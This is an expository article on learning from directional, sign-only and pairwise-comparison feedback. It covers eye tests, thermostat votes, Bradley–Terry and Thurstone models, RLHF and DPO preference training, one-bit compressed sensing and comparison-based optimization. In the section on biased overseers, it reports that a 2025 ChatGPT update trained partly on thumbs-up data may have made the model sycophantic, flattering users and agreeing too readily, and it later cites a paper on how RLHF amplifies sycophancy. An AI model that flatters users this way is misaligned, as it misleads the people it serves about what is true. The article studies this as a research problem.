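# Directional and one-bit feedback in optimization and preference learning

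## Which kinds of feedback say only which way to move?

Directional feedback is information about which way a learner should change, but not how far. In its simplest form it is one bit, such as "up" or "down", or a choice between two options. Eye tests use it, and so do many methods for teaching robots, tuning search engines and training language models. The usual reason for using it is that people find it easy to give. Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot (2016), in *A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits*, point out that people find it easier to judge that A is better than B than to value A at 42 and B at 33.

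Each of these settings has a learner, an objective and an overseer. The learner is the thing being adjusted, such as a lens prescription, a robot's motion or a language model. The objective is the quantity the adjustments should increase. The overseer is the person, group or model whose judgements guide the learner, and it has only partial information about the objective. In an eye test, for example, the patient can tell which letters look sharper but doesn't know which lens would be best, so the examiner works out the lens from the patient's answers.

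### From a score down to a thumb

In an office with a thermostat and a fan, one more degree might raise the occupants' comfort by 3 points on some scale, while one more notch on the fan might lower it by 0.1. The pair (3, −0.1) is then the gradient of comfort at the current settings. A gradient lists how fast the objective, here comfort, changes as each control goes up. It points in the direction of steepest improvement, and its length gives the steepness. A learner that received the gradient would know how much each control matters. Overseers can rarely supply it, so designers use less informative feedback.

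A numerical score is the most informative feedback most people can give, but a score of 6 out of 10 gives an amount and no direction. The learner has to try several settings and compare their scores to find out which direction raises the score. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses ratings from 1 to 10. Scores can also come from a program that checks answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes a reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in which an answer that fully matches the known solution scores 2 points, a partial mismatch scores −1.5 and a missing answer scores −2.

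A direction vector is the gradient scaled to length one, here about (0.999, −0.033). It gives the learner the right mixture of changes (nearly all temperature, with slightly less fan) but not the size of the step. A person who nudges a robot arm gives similar feedback. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) presents a teaching method that ignores the size of each correction, because people who must also choose the size easily overcorrect. The method assumes only that each correction points in a direction that improves the robot's motion. This assumption is weak, because any direction less than a right angle from the gradient satisfies it if the step is small enough.

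The next kind, sign-only feedback, gives a sign for each coordinate. The office learner now receives (+, −), meaning warmer and less fan. The signs don't show that a degree matters thirty times as much as a notch of the fan. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) describes COACH, a robot-teaching framework that uses this kind of feedback. The teacher sends −1, 0 or +1 for each dimension of the robot's action, and the designer fixes the size of the implied error in advance.

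One stage of the eye test has the same form with a single coordinate. In the procedure described in *Theoretical derivation and clinical validation of the resolution limit of human eye*, the patient looks at letters on a red and a green background and reports which are clearer, without estimating an amount. If the red side is clearer, the examiner adds minus power in steps of 0.25 dioptres (the unit of lens strength) until the two look equal. If the green side is clearer, the examiner first adds 0.75 dioptres of plus power to make the red side clearer, then adds minus power in the same steps.

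A choice between two options does not even give a direction. The learner proposes two options, and a comparison oracle, which is any source that reports only which of two things is better, picks one. Optometrists use this kind of feedback in the cross-cylinder test for astigmatism, described in *Retinal Image Simulation of Subjective Refraction Techniques*. The examiner flips a lens in front of the eye, and the patient chooses the better of two blurred images. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts comparisons and rankings among the most common kinds of feedback in its field.

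Engineers can compare two search ranking programs without asking anyone to judge them. They interleave the programs' results on one page and record which program's results people click. According to *Multi-Dueling Bandits and Their Application to Online Ranker Evaluation* (2016), interleaving detects even small differences in quality with ten to a hundred times less data than absolute measures need.

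A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single option ranks at the bottom. It carries one bit, as a comparison does, but that bit records whether the option met the user's own standard, which the learner never sees. It therefore doesn't rank two answers that both get a thumbs-up. A comparison does rank two answers, though the winner may still be bad.

The simpler kinds of feedback on this list are attractive because people can give more of them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the trade-off between rich and efficient feedback as fundamental. *Humans-as-a-sensor for buildings* (2020) reports 4,378 votes, such as "prefer warmer" and "prefer dimmer", from 30 people in office buildings over two weeks, or about 146 votes per person. The same people would probably not have filled in that many careful rating forms.

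### How choices turn into amounts

Ordinal information gives the order of two options, such as that A is better than B. Cardinal information also gives the gap, which is the difference in true value between them. Scores are meant to be cardinal, while signs and choices are ordinal, at least when taken individually.

Repeated choices between the same two items can reveal something about the size of the gap between them, though a single choice reveals very little. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone noted that someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions will sometimes reverse the verdict. He supposed that each sample produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever impression is higher on that occasion. The closer the two typical values are, the more often the fluctuations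 change the outcome, so the share of choices that go to one sample depends on the size of the gap.

In the simplest version all impressions fluctuate independently, by the same amount, along a normal curve. With one standard deviation of that fluctuation as the unit, the chance of choosing A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{v_A - v_B}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the true values and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

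$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(v_A - v_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}.$$

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the Bradley-Terry model for chess in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the many arguments that lead to it. One argument assumes only that odds multiply, so if people prefer A to B at 3 to 1, and B to C at 3 to 1, they should prefer A to C at 9 to 1.

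Suppose an overseer picks A over B in 75 comparisons out of 100. Under Bradley–Terry, the gap between them is the logarithm of the odds, ln 3, or about 1.10. Under Thurstone's version it is about 0.95. The two models use different units, so it makes more sense to compare ratios. A share of 90% gives gaps of 2.20 and 1.81, which are 2.0 and 1.9 times the gaps at 75%. The ratios differ much only near certainty. At 99% they are 4.2 and 3.4. Hamilton and colleagues note that in practice the fitted models are usually very similar.

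Either way, the amounts are inferred from the overseer's inconsistency and an assumption about how that inconsistency is distributed. Even then, only the differences between values can be recovered, not their absolute levels.

### Preference training

Developers of language models use the Bradley–Terry model in reverse, to infer values from choices. Zeng and colleagues describe the standard method. Labellers see a prompt with two answers and mark the one they prefer. A reward model, usually a second neural network, assigns each answer a number $r$, and training adjusts it to make the recorded choices probable. For each pair the penalty is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $w$ marks the preferred answer and $l$ the rejected one. The penalty is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. The developer then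 trains the language model by reinforcement learning, scoring the answers it tries and adjusting it to produce answers with a high $r$. A second penalty, with weight β, keeps the language model close to its starting point.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning problem above has an exact solution, and in that solution

$$r_w - r_l = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right],$$

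where π is the probability that the trained model gives to an answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the starting model. Putting the right-hand side into the penalty for pairs leaves a formula with no $r$ in it, so the developer can train the language model on the choices directly. The original paper reported results as good as reinforcement learning or better. Zeng and colleagues are cooler about it, and cite a later test on a dialogue data set in which GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the reinforcement-learning model in 42% of cases and the DPO model in 30%, with the rest ties.

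Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be used in the same way. *KTO* (2024) introduced a method that learns from single answers labeled good or bad, reasoning that a larger volume of data could make up for a weaker signal. *SLIME* (2026), a later paper on preference training, explains that KTO weights the two labels separately so that it can handle far fewer good examples than bad ones. In all of these methods, people supply binary judgments, and a formula computes the numbers used to train the model.

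### Three ways for an overseer to be wrong

Whether coarse feedback helps or hurts depends on the overseer's weaknesses. In *Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints*, Awalgaonkar, Bilionis and colleagues (2019) had office occupants answer "prefer warmer", "prefer cooler" or "satisfied" after half an hour at a given temperature. They treated each answer as the sign of the slope of the occupant's comfort curve at that temperature, which was positive for "prefer warmer", negative for "prefer cooler" and zero for "satisfied". They had considered asking occupants to compare two temperatures but decided against it because the room took about half an hour to change and people were likely to forget how the earlier temperature had felt. With a program choosing each new temperature to try, between 5 and 11 answers were enough to locate a preferred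 temperature.

Suppose the people in such an office are most comfortable at 22 °C, the room is at 20 °C, and one of them, the overseer, answers for everybody.

The overseer may have a scale error, such as asking for 8 degrees more when 2 would do. The direction is right, and the overseer would ask for more in a colder room, so the judgements are in the right order but the amounts are too large. If the controller receives only the word "warmer", the exaggerated amount doesn't reach it. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed Michigan residents and found some who turned the thermostat far up because they thought it would warm the house faster. An ordinary thermostat only switches the furnace on and off, so the extra degrees don't speed up heating. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held this theory.

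Reviewers also use the same scoring scale differently, a problem that gives *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) its title. The paper describes the common remedy of discarding the scores and keeping only the ranking.

Or the overseer may be biased. For example, an overseer who sits beside a cold window may be most comfortable at 24 °C. They will correctly answer "warmer" at 20 °C, but they will also answer "warmer" at 23 °C, which is wrong for everyone else. Keeping only the direction of the answer doesn't remove this bias, because the direction itself is wrong, and more votes from the same overseer will only hold the room more firmly at 24 °C. The votes look exactly like those of an unbiased overseer in an office where everybody likes 24 °C.

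Similar biases occur outside offices. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal in a model update. The company later said that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The form of the question can also create a bias. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) reports that interleaved tests agreed in direction with ordinary A/B tests, which show each ranking to a separate group of users, 82% of the time. Some disagreements arose when a new ranking gave up a little booking appeal for a second goal. Its listings looked worse next to the old ranking's listings, so interleaving showed a significant loss, but users who saw the new ranking alone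 booked as much as before.

The third fault is random noise. The overseer's answer can change from one day to the next because they have just climbed the stairs or are getting a cold. In the model used by Awalgaonkar and colleagues, the answer almost always has the right sign where the comfort curve is steep, and any answer is equally likely near the best temperature. Repeating the question and taking the majority answer reduces errors from noise, but not from bias. If each answer is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 21 answers is right about 97% of the time.

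A second measurement makes it possible to separate bias from noise. In *Evaluation of a New Algorithm‐Based Approach in Subjective Refraction*, Salah-Mabed, Péan and Gatinel (2026) had 107 patients examined twice, once by an expert optometrist and once by a system that dictates closed questions. The average difference in overall lens power was 0.01 dioptres, though one component of astigmatism showed a small systematic difference of 0.05 dioptres. For individual patients, the two results could still differ by about half a dioptre in either direction, or two steps of the lens set. Both examinations began from the same machine reading and relied on the same patient's answers, so these figures would not show a bias common to both.

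## What do signs and comparisons preserve, and what do they erase?

Suppose first that the overseer in the office has no scale error, no bias and no noise. They can compare any two settings of the thermostat and fan, they always pick the better one, and they never change their mind. A learner could ask this overseer unlimited questions and still not learn everything about their values.

### Error-free comparisons

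An overseer who values 20, 21 and 22 °C at 1, 2 and 3 points of comfort would compare any two of these temperatures the same way as an overseer who values them at 1, 2 and 1,000 points. In general, if $f$ is the objective and $\varphi$ is any strictly increasing function, then $f(x) > f(y)$ exactly when $\varphi(f(x)) > \varphi(f(y))$, so a comparison oracle gives the same answers for $f$ and $\varphi \circ f$.

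Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, also prove the converse: if two objectives produce the same comparisons everywhere, one must be an increasing function of the other. They illustrate this with three functions on a plane, where lower values are better: the distance from the centre, which is convex; the logarithm of one plus that distance, which is not; and a function that follows the logarithm out to a distance of 1 and then jumps up to the distance itself. A method that uses only comparisons would visit the same points on all three. Such a method therefore can't be guaranteed to get within 0.1 of the best value without an added assumption about the objective. Scheinberg and Xiong instead measure progress by how far the options that tie with the current one lie from the best option.

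The direction of the gradient survives. If φ is smooth and has a positive slope, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla \varphi(f(x)) = \varphi'(f(x))\,\nabla f(x),$$

so φ multiplies the gradient by a positive number, which changes its length and nothing else. The office had a gradient of (3, −0.1). If comfort currently stands at 50 points and we square the scale, the gradient becomes (300, −10). Both point in the direction (0.999, −0.033), and in both a degree matters as much as thirty notches of the fan. Comparisons can therefore reveal the exchange rate between two controls, which is a kind of amount, but not how much either control matters in points.

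Comparisons preserve the order of individual scores, but they don't determine which option has the higher average. Suppose a delivery robot scores 0, 0 and 16 on three runs of one route and 4 on every run of another. The first route has the higher average, 5.3 against 4. Taking square roots keeps all the scores in order, but the averages become 1.3 and 2, so the second route comes out ahead. *Theoretical Analysis of Explicit Averaging and Novel Sign Averaging in Comparison-Based Search* (2024) points out this problem in search methods that average noisy scores before comparing them. Averaging the signs of the individual comparisons avoids it, since the second route wins two runs out of three on either scale. But if the original scores correctly measure how good each run was, the first route is better and sign averaging picks the wrong one. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial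 Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) accordingly conclude that error-free comparisons of outcomes carry too little information to find the best behaviour when outcomes depend on chance.

### One-bit compressed sensing

Signal processing has a cleaner version of the same problem. A comparator, a circuit that reports only whether a voltage is above or below zero, is cheap, fast and uses little power, so engineers have asked how much of a signal they can reconstruct from its output. The signal is an unknown list of numbers $x$. Each measurement multiplies the entries of $x$ by known weights $a_i$, adds up the results and keeps the sign of the sum:

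$$y_i = \operatorname{sign}(\langle a_i, x\rangle).$$

Multiplying $x$ by ten multiplies every sum by ten but doesn't change any signs. In *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on One-Bit Compressed Sensing of Approximately Sparse Signals*, Chen, Mazumdar and Yuan (2026) write that there is "no hope" of recovering the length of $x$ in this model.

Comparisons can still recover the gradient's direction. In the office, let $x$ be the gradient (3, −0.1), and ask whether a quarter of a degree more warmth together with five more notches of fan would be an improvement. The sum is 0.75 − 0.5, so the answer is yes. With ten notches it is 0.75 − 1, so the answer is no. One degree therefore offsets between 20 and 40 notches, and further questions would narrow the range towards 30. A gradient of (300, −10), which has the same direction, would produce the same answers to every question. Cai, McKenzie and colleagues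 (2022) turned this way of estimating direction into an optimization method in *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator*.

How quickly the estimated direction improves with more measurements depends on the signal $x$. If only $k$ entries of $x$ are nonzero, the worst-case error after $m$ measurements can shrink in proportion to $k/m$, so doubling the measurements halves the error. Real signals usually also have many small entries. For such signals, the best known methods had an error of order $(k/m)^{1/3}$, so halving the error takes eight times as many measurements. Chen and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better by constructing two signals that are about $(k/m)^{1/3}$ apart but produce identical signs on every measurement.

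To get the length back, the engineer can add a known offset before taking the sign:

$$y_i = \operatorname{sign}(\langle a_i, x\rangle + b_i).$$

The offset stays the same size when $x$ grows, so it provides a fixed reference for measuring the length of $x$. *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation* (Knudson, Saab and Ward, 2014) describes a simple version that compares every sum with the same threshold. If the weights come from a standard normal distribution, the sums are normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to the length of $x$. With a threshold of 1, about 84% of the sums fall below it if the length is 1, 69% if the length is 2 and 54% if the length is 10, so the engineer can estimate the length from the share. With a threshold of 0, the share is 50% for every length.

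The share changes less and less as the length grows, so estimating the length of a longer signal takes more measurements. If the length lies between $r$ and $R$, Knudson and colleagues' method requires on the order of $R^4/(r^2\delta^2)$ measurements to estimate it to within $\delta$. Doubling $R$ multiplies that number by sixteen.

Random offsets, which engineers call dither, work too. Engineers add this noise on purpose before taking the sign, and they record its values. *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals* (2014) remarks that noise can help with reconstruction in this way.

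However, whether noise preserves information about a signal's length depends on where it enters. Cai and colleagues rely on a theorem in which each sign flips with a fixed probability after the measurement. The learner can still recover the direction with more measurements, but the flips don't reveal the length because they are equally common for long and short signals. Noise added before the sign is taken often flips the sign of a sum close to zero and rarely flips that of a large one, so the frequency of flips depends on size.

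### How errors carry gaps

An inconsistent overseer's answers can already contain this useful kind of noise. In Thurstone's model, a random fluctuation is added to the gap, and the answer to a comparison is the sign of the sum. This is a one-bit measurement with an offset, except that the learner never sees the offset and has to assume its distribution.

An overseer who makes mistakes can therefore be more informative than one who doesn't. Skalse and colleagues consider an overseer who compares stretches of behaviour by their total reward. If the overseer errs exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, with a known noise level, then unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur. If the overseer never errs, the result depends on the environment. At best, the comparisons determine the rewards up to a common multiplier, because comparing sums of several rewards gives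 information about their relative sizes. At worst, they determine only the order of the rewards and whether each is positive, zero or negative.

The result assumes infinite data, but in practice large gaps take many comparisons to estimate precisely. After $n$ comparisons in which the better option wins with probability $p$, the standard error of the estimated Bradley–Terry gap is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. The last column of the table gives the number of comparisons needed to reduce this error to 0.23.

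| Gap | Win rate | Upsets | Information about the order, per answer | Comparisons to measure the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1 in 3.7 | 0.16 bit | 100 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1 in 8.4 | 0.47 bit | 190 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 in 149 | 0.94 bit | 3,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1 in 22,000 | 0.999 bit | 430,000 |

All the evidence about the size of a gap comes from upsets, in which the worse option wins, and these are rare when the gap is large. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an option that is better by 5 has a 51% chance of winning 100 comparisons out of 100, and an option that is better by 10 has a 99.5% chance. A perfect record is therefore likely whether the gap is 10, 20 or 1,000, and the gap that fits it best is infinite. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that the worst-case error grows without limit unless the learner knows a cap on the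 values in advance.

With such a cap and a known noise level, Shah and colleagues find that the error falls at the same rate with the number of judgements for comparisons as for numerical scores, although a comparison yields at most one bit and a score could in principle yield many. The errors differ only by a constant factor. That factor gets worse as the range of values widens, so the result is encouraging mostly for options of similar quality.

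Intermediate options make large gaps easier to measure. Suppose ten steps of size 1 lead from the worse option to the better one. With about 1,000 comparisons on each step, or 10,000 in all, a learner could estimate the total gap of 10 as precisely as with 430,000 direct comparisons. The estimate then depends on the model being right about how gaps add up.

The fourth column comes from information theory. If both orders are equally likely beforehand and an answer is right with probability $p$, the answer carries

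$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about which option is better. At 73% reliability that is 0.16 bit, so it takes at least six such answers to carry as much as one error-free answer. The table runs in opposite directions here. An answer about a gap of 10 settles the order almost completely and contributes next to nothing to measuring the gap, while an answer about a gap of 1 says little about the order but is worth thousands of times more as a measurement of size.

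### Scale and noise come as a product

The Bradley–Terry formula in its simplest form has no noise level, because it takes the noise as its unit. Written out in full, the chance of choosing A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = F\!\left(\frac{v_A - v_B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where σ is the noise level and $F$ is the logistic curve, or the normal curve in Thurstone's version. One overseer may see a gap of 1 and judge with a noise level of 1. Another may see a gap of 10 and judge with a noise level of 10. Both choose A 73% of the time. No number of comparisons can distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones, because multiplying all values and the noise by the same constant leaves every probability unchanged, as *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) notes. Even a model that sorts the options into groups, each with its own noise scale,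 leaves one scale for the analyst to fix, according to *Nested logit* (2026).

Analysts fix the scale by choosing a unit. Most set the noise to 1. Economists who study purchases can instead set the weight on price to −1, which expresses every other weight as a sum of money, as *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) explains. The price then sets the scale, as a known offset does in a sensor. In a psychological model of decision-making where evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, choices also depend only on the threshold multiplied by the gap. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to separate the two.

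The choice of unit affects the result of preference training. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability, the true reward gap between them is 1 and the penalty weight β is 1. If the overseer's noise level is 1, the learner infers a gap of 1 and the trained model favours the better answer by 2.7 to 1. If the noise level is 2, the learner infers a gap of 0.5 and the ratio falls to 1.6 to 1, even though the overseer's values haven't changed. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) avoids this by fixing how far the model may move from its starting point instead of fixing β, so the overall scale of the rewards makes no difference.

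### If the assumed curve is wrong

Assuming the wrong curve is a more serious problem than assuming the wrong unit. One of the links between gap and win rate that Kallus tests is nearly flat around zero, which represents an overseer who hardly notices small differences but is sure about large ones. In the most extreme setting, a gap of 1 gives a win rate of 56% and a gap of 2 gives 94%. A learner that assumed the Bradley–Terry curve would infer gaps of 0.24 and 2.76, making the second more than eleven times the first instead of twice as large. In simulations with 1,000 preference pairs, repeated 1,000 times, DPO did well when the link was logistic and worse the further the link was from logistic. A method that estimated the curve from the data was the best of those tested at every setting.

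*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) gives a smaller example. Fitting the standard logistic curve to data whose noise had a different distribution biased one item's estimated value by more than 0.16. In one of the cases, the true noise was also logistic but with a different spread, so at least some of that bias comes from measuring values in different units.

A wrong curve can even reverse the direction of a preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs four answers, three of which form a cycle: b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time, and c beats b 64% of the time. No set of values could produce those numbers. The paper then splits the answers into two groups. The log-odds of the choices favour one group on average, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives that group the lower average reward.

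The learner doesn't have to know the curve in advance if it has enough options to compare. Suppose A beats B exactly as often as B beats C. Those two gaps must be equal whatever the curve, so the win rate of A over C gives the height of the curve at twice that gap. More comparisons of this kind determine the rest of the curve. Kallus proves that with at least three options, and a rich enough set of gaps between them, this determines the values up to a shift and a change of unit. The argument requires that the same curve apply to every pair and that the curve rise with the gap. If an overseer is right 90% of the time regardless of the gap, the comparisons carry no information about its size.

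A mixed group of overseers generally breaks the first condition, even if each member follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user. One type values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has a higher average value than the first, 5 against 4.5, but DPO ranks the first above the second when the noise level is 1. When the noise level is 2, DPO ranks the second above the first. With a single overseer, changing the noise level would change only the unit of the values, not the order of the answers. The paper also proves that anonymous choices cannot reveal a mixed group's average values.

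### Choices between gambles

Choices between gambles, instead of between guaranteed outcomes, can reveal gaps without relying on the overseer's mistakes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern described this method in the 1940s in their work on game theory.

Suppose the worst temperature available in the office is 18 °C, with a value of 0, and the best is 22 °C, with a value of 1. The overseer chooses between 20 °C for certain and a gamble in which the thermostat settles at 22 °C with probability $p$ and at 18 °C otherwise. The gamble's expected value is $p$. If the overseer is indifferent when $p$ is 0.6, then 20 °C has a value of 0.6, so the step from 18 to 20 °C adds 0.6 and the step from 20 to 22 °C adds 0.4. Each answer shows whether the learner should raise or lower $p$, so seven error-free answers can narrow the value of 20 °C to an interval of less than 0.01.

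This works because applying an increasing function to the values can change which of two averages is larger. The ranking of the robot's two routes reversed when the scores were replaced by their square roots, so an overseer's choice between a one-in-three chance of 16 and a certain 4 would show which of the two scales they used. Only adding the same constant to all the values, or multiplying them by a positive constant, leaves every choice between gambles the same. Skalse and colleagues apply this classical result to reward learning.

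The overseer has to meet stricter conditions than in an ordinary comparison. They must be able to rank every pair of gambles, without cycles. For any option between the best and the worst, there must be some probability at which they are indifferent between that option and a gamble that gives the best with that probability and the worst otherwise. If they prefer A to B, they must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is. They must also use the stated probabilities without distorting them. If someone treats a 60% chance as 50%, the learner will record a value of 0.6 for a temperature that is really worth 0.5.

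The choices also remain noisy. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) estimates the noise level together with the values, and notes that the choices become practically random if the noise is large enough. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) shows that fixing the worst and best outcomes at 0 and 1 resolves the ambiguity between scale and noise, since the noise then has a definite size relative to the full range. This works for only one overseer at a time, because two people's scales will both run from 0 to 1 even if one of them cares ten times as much about the temperature.

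## How many more questions does it take to find the best option by comparison?

A learner can find the best option from comparisons alone, without knowing how much better one option is than another, but it may have to ask more questions. How many more depends mostly on whether the overseer stays reliable when two options are nearly equal.

### Bisection and its one weakness

Suppose the best temperature for the office lies somewhere between 16 and 26 °C. The learner sets the thermostat to 21 °C and the overseer answers "warmer", which rules out everything below 21 °C. The learner next tries 23.5 °C, the middle of the remaining range. This method, called bisection, halves the interval with each correct answer, so ten correct answers shrink it 1,024-fold, to about a hundredth of a degree.

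A comparison oracle works just as well if the learner asks about two temperatures close together, such as 20.9 and 21.1 °C, since the better one shows which way comfort rises. Comparing temperatures further apart is slightly less efficient. Golden-section search, which reuses one of the two temperatures in the next question, keeps 62% of the interval each time and needs 15 comparisons to narrow it as much as bisection does in 10.

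One early error can permanently exclude the optimum. If the best temperature is 22.3 °C and the overseer wrongly answers "cooler" at 21 °C, the learner discards everything above 21 °C. Even if every later answer is correct, the search ends at 21 °C. An overseer who is right 70% of the time gives ten correct answers in a row less than 3% of the time.

Asking each question several times and taking the majority answer makes the search more reliable. If the overseer answers correctly 70% of the time, asking 25 times gets each step right 98% of the time. A ten-step search then takes 250 questions, and all ten steps are right in about 84% of searches. Raising the share of fully correct searches to 98% takes 47 questions per step, or 470 in total.

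A better method never discards any part of the range. The learner divides the range into 1,024 small intervals, gives each the same weight, and always asks at the point with half the total weight on either side. If the overseer is right 70% of the time, the learner responds to "warmer" by multiplying every weight above that point by 1.4 and every weight below it by 0.6. A wrong answer reduces the true interval's weight, but later answers can restore it. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) lists work on noisy search going back to a 1974 paper by Burnashev and Zigangirov. Another approach lets the search step back when later answers contradict an earlier one. *Compressed Communication Complexity of Longest Common Prefixes* (2018) restates a theorem by Feige and colleagues that such a search finds the right one of $n$ places, with failure chance $Q$, in a number of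 steps proportional to $\log(n/Q)$.

*Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that the average number of questions any of these methods needs can't fall much below $\log_2 n$ divided by the information in each answer. An answer that is right 70% of the time carries 0.12 bit, so finding one of 1,024 intervals takes at least about 84 questions on average, roughly eight times the 10 needed when every answer is right.

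### Which way is up with a hundred controls?

With many controls, the learner first has to find out which mixture of changes is an improvement. Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, describe a routine, adapted from earlier work by Zhang and Li, that estimates the direction of the gradient from comparisons of nearby points:

1. Change one control at a time by a tiny amount and ask whether the result is better. With $n$ controls this takes $n$ comparisons and gives the sign of every slope.
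2. Find the control that matters most. To test two controls against each other, move one in its good direction and the other in its bad direction at the same time. If the result is an improvement, the first control matters more. A tournament of such tests takes $n-1$ comparisons.
3. For every other control, use bisection to find how large a change in the strongest control exactly cancels a change in this one. That gives the ratio of the two slopes.

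Putting the ratios in a list and scaling the list to length one gives the direction. In the office, the learner would find that warmth helps, that more fan hurts, that temperature matters more, and finally that one degree offsets thirty notches. For an error of at most δ in the direction, the routine uses

$$2n - 1 + (n-1)\left\lceil \log_2 \frac{8\sqrt{n}}{\delta} \right\rceil$$

comparisons. With 100 controls and an error of 0.2, that is 1,090. The changes have to be small enough that the slopes barely vary over them, and the routine fails where the gradient is close to zero.

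*Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes the $\sqrt{n}$ from the logarithm. Its method first picks $n$ random directions at right angles to each other, uses comparisons to find which way along each one improves the objective, and averages the results into a rough guess. It then measures all other directions against that guess instead of against the strongest single control. The number of comparisons grows as $n\log(1/\delta)$, and the paper proves that no method can improve on this growth. In tests on a quadratic function, the method averaged 85 comparisons for 10 controls, 461 for 50 and 930 for 100, over 100 runs for each size. On a harder test function with 100 controls, reducing the target error from 0.2 to 0.01 raised the count only from 926 to 1,321.

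They also give a way to check a proposed direction with a number of comparisons that doesn't grow with $n$. That number is 3,516 in their algorithm, so with 100 controls, estimating the direction from scratch takes fewer comparisons.

The number of comparisons can also fall well below $n$ if only a few controls matter. With the one-bit sensing method of Cai and colleagues, it grows with $s\log(2n/s)$, where $s$ is roughly the number of controls that matter. They had in mind cases like adjusting an exoskeleton for the comfort of someone with impaired legs. However, their method needs many more comparisons as the direction has to be more precise, and this number rises much faster than it does with bisection.

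### From directions to the best option

Optimization papers usually minimize a loss, such as discomfort, so lower is better from here on. Most also assume that the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys to get stuck in, and smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

A learner that knows the downhill direction can take a step of a chosen length that way, estimate the direction again, and repeat. These steps are called normalized because their length doesn't depend on the length of the gradient. Alternatively, the learner can use a cutting plane, which is a flat boundary through the current point at right angles to the gradient. If the loss is convex, no point on the uphill side can be better than the current point, so the learner discards that side, moves to the middle of what remains, and repeats the process. This is bisection in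 many dimensions, and some methods for teaching robots also use it.

To compare the costs, let $R$ be a cap on the distance from the starting point to the best one, and let ε be the loss the learner will tolerate above the minimum. The difficulty of the task is then

$$A = \frac{LR^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The initial loss exceeds the minimum by at most $LR^2/2$, so $A = 100$ means reducing the worst possible excess by a factor of 50. In 2024 Zhang and Li showed that normalized steps need about $dA$ comparisons and cutting planes need about $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of controls. They left open whether methods using only comparisons could match the faster methods that use numerical feedback.

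Richtárik and Mahran answered this in November 2026 with a method that needs

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{A}\,\big[d\log(2dA) + \log^2(2A)\big]\right)$$

comparisons for any $A \ge 1$, counting all those spent on estimating directions. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors, which are not small, and takes 1,000 controls and $A = 10{,}000$ as an example.

| Method | Growth | Queries in the example |
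|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, older ellipsoid method | $d^4$ | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Comparisons, normalized steps | $dA$ | 10,000,000 |
| Comparisons, cutting planes | $d^2$ | 1,000,000 |
| Comparisons, Richtárik and Mahran | $d\sqrt{A}$ | 100,000 |
| Exact function values | $d\sqrt{A}$ | 100,000 |

The last two rows are the same apart from logarithmic factors, so a learner that receives one bit per question needs about as many questions as one that receives the exact loss.

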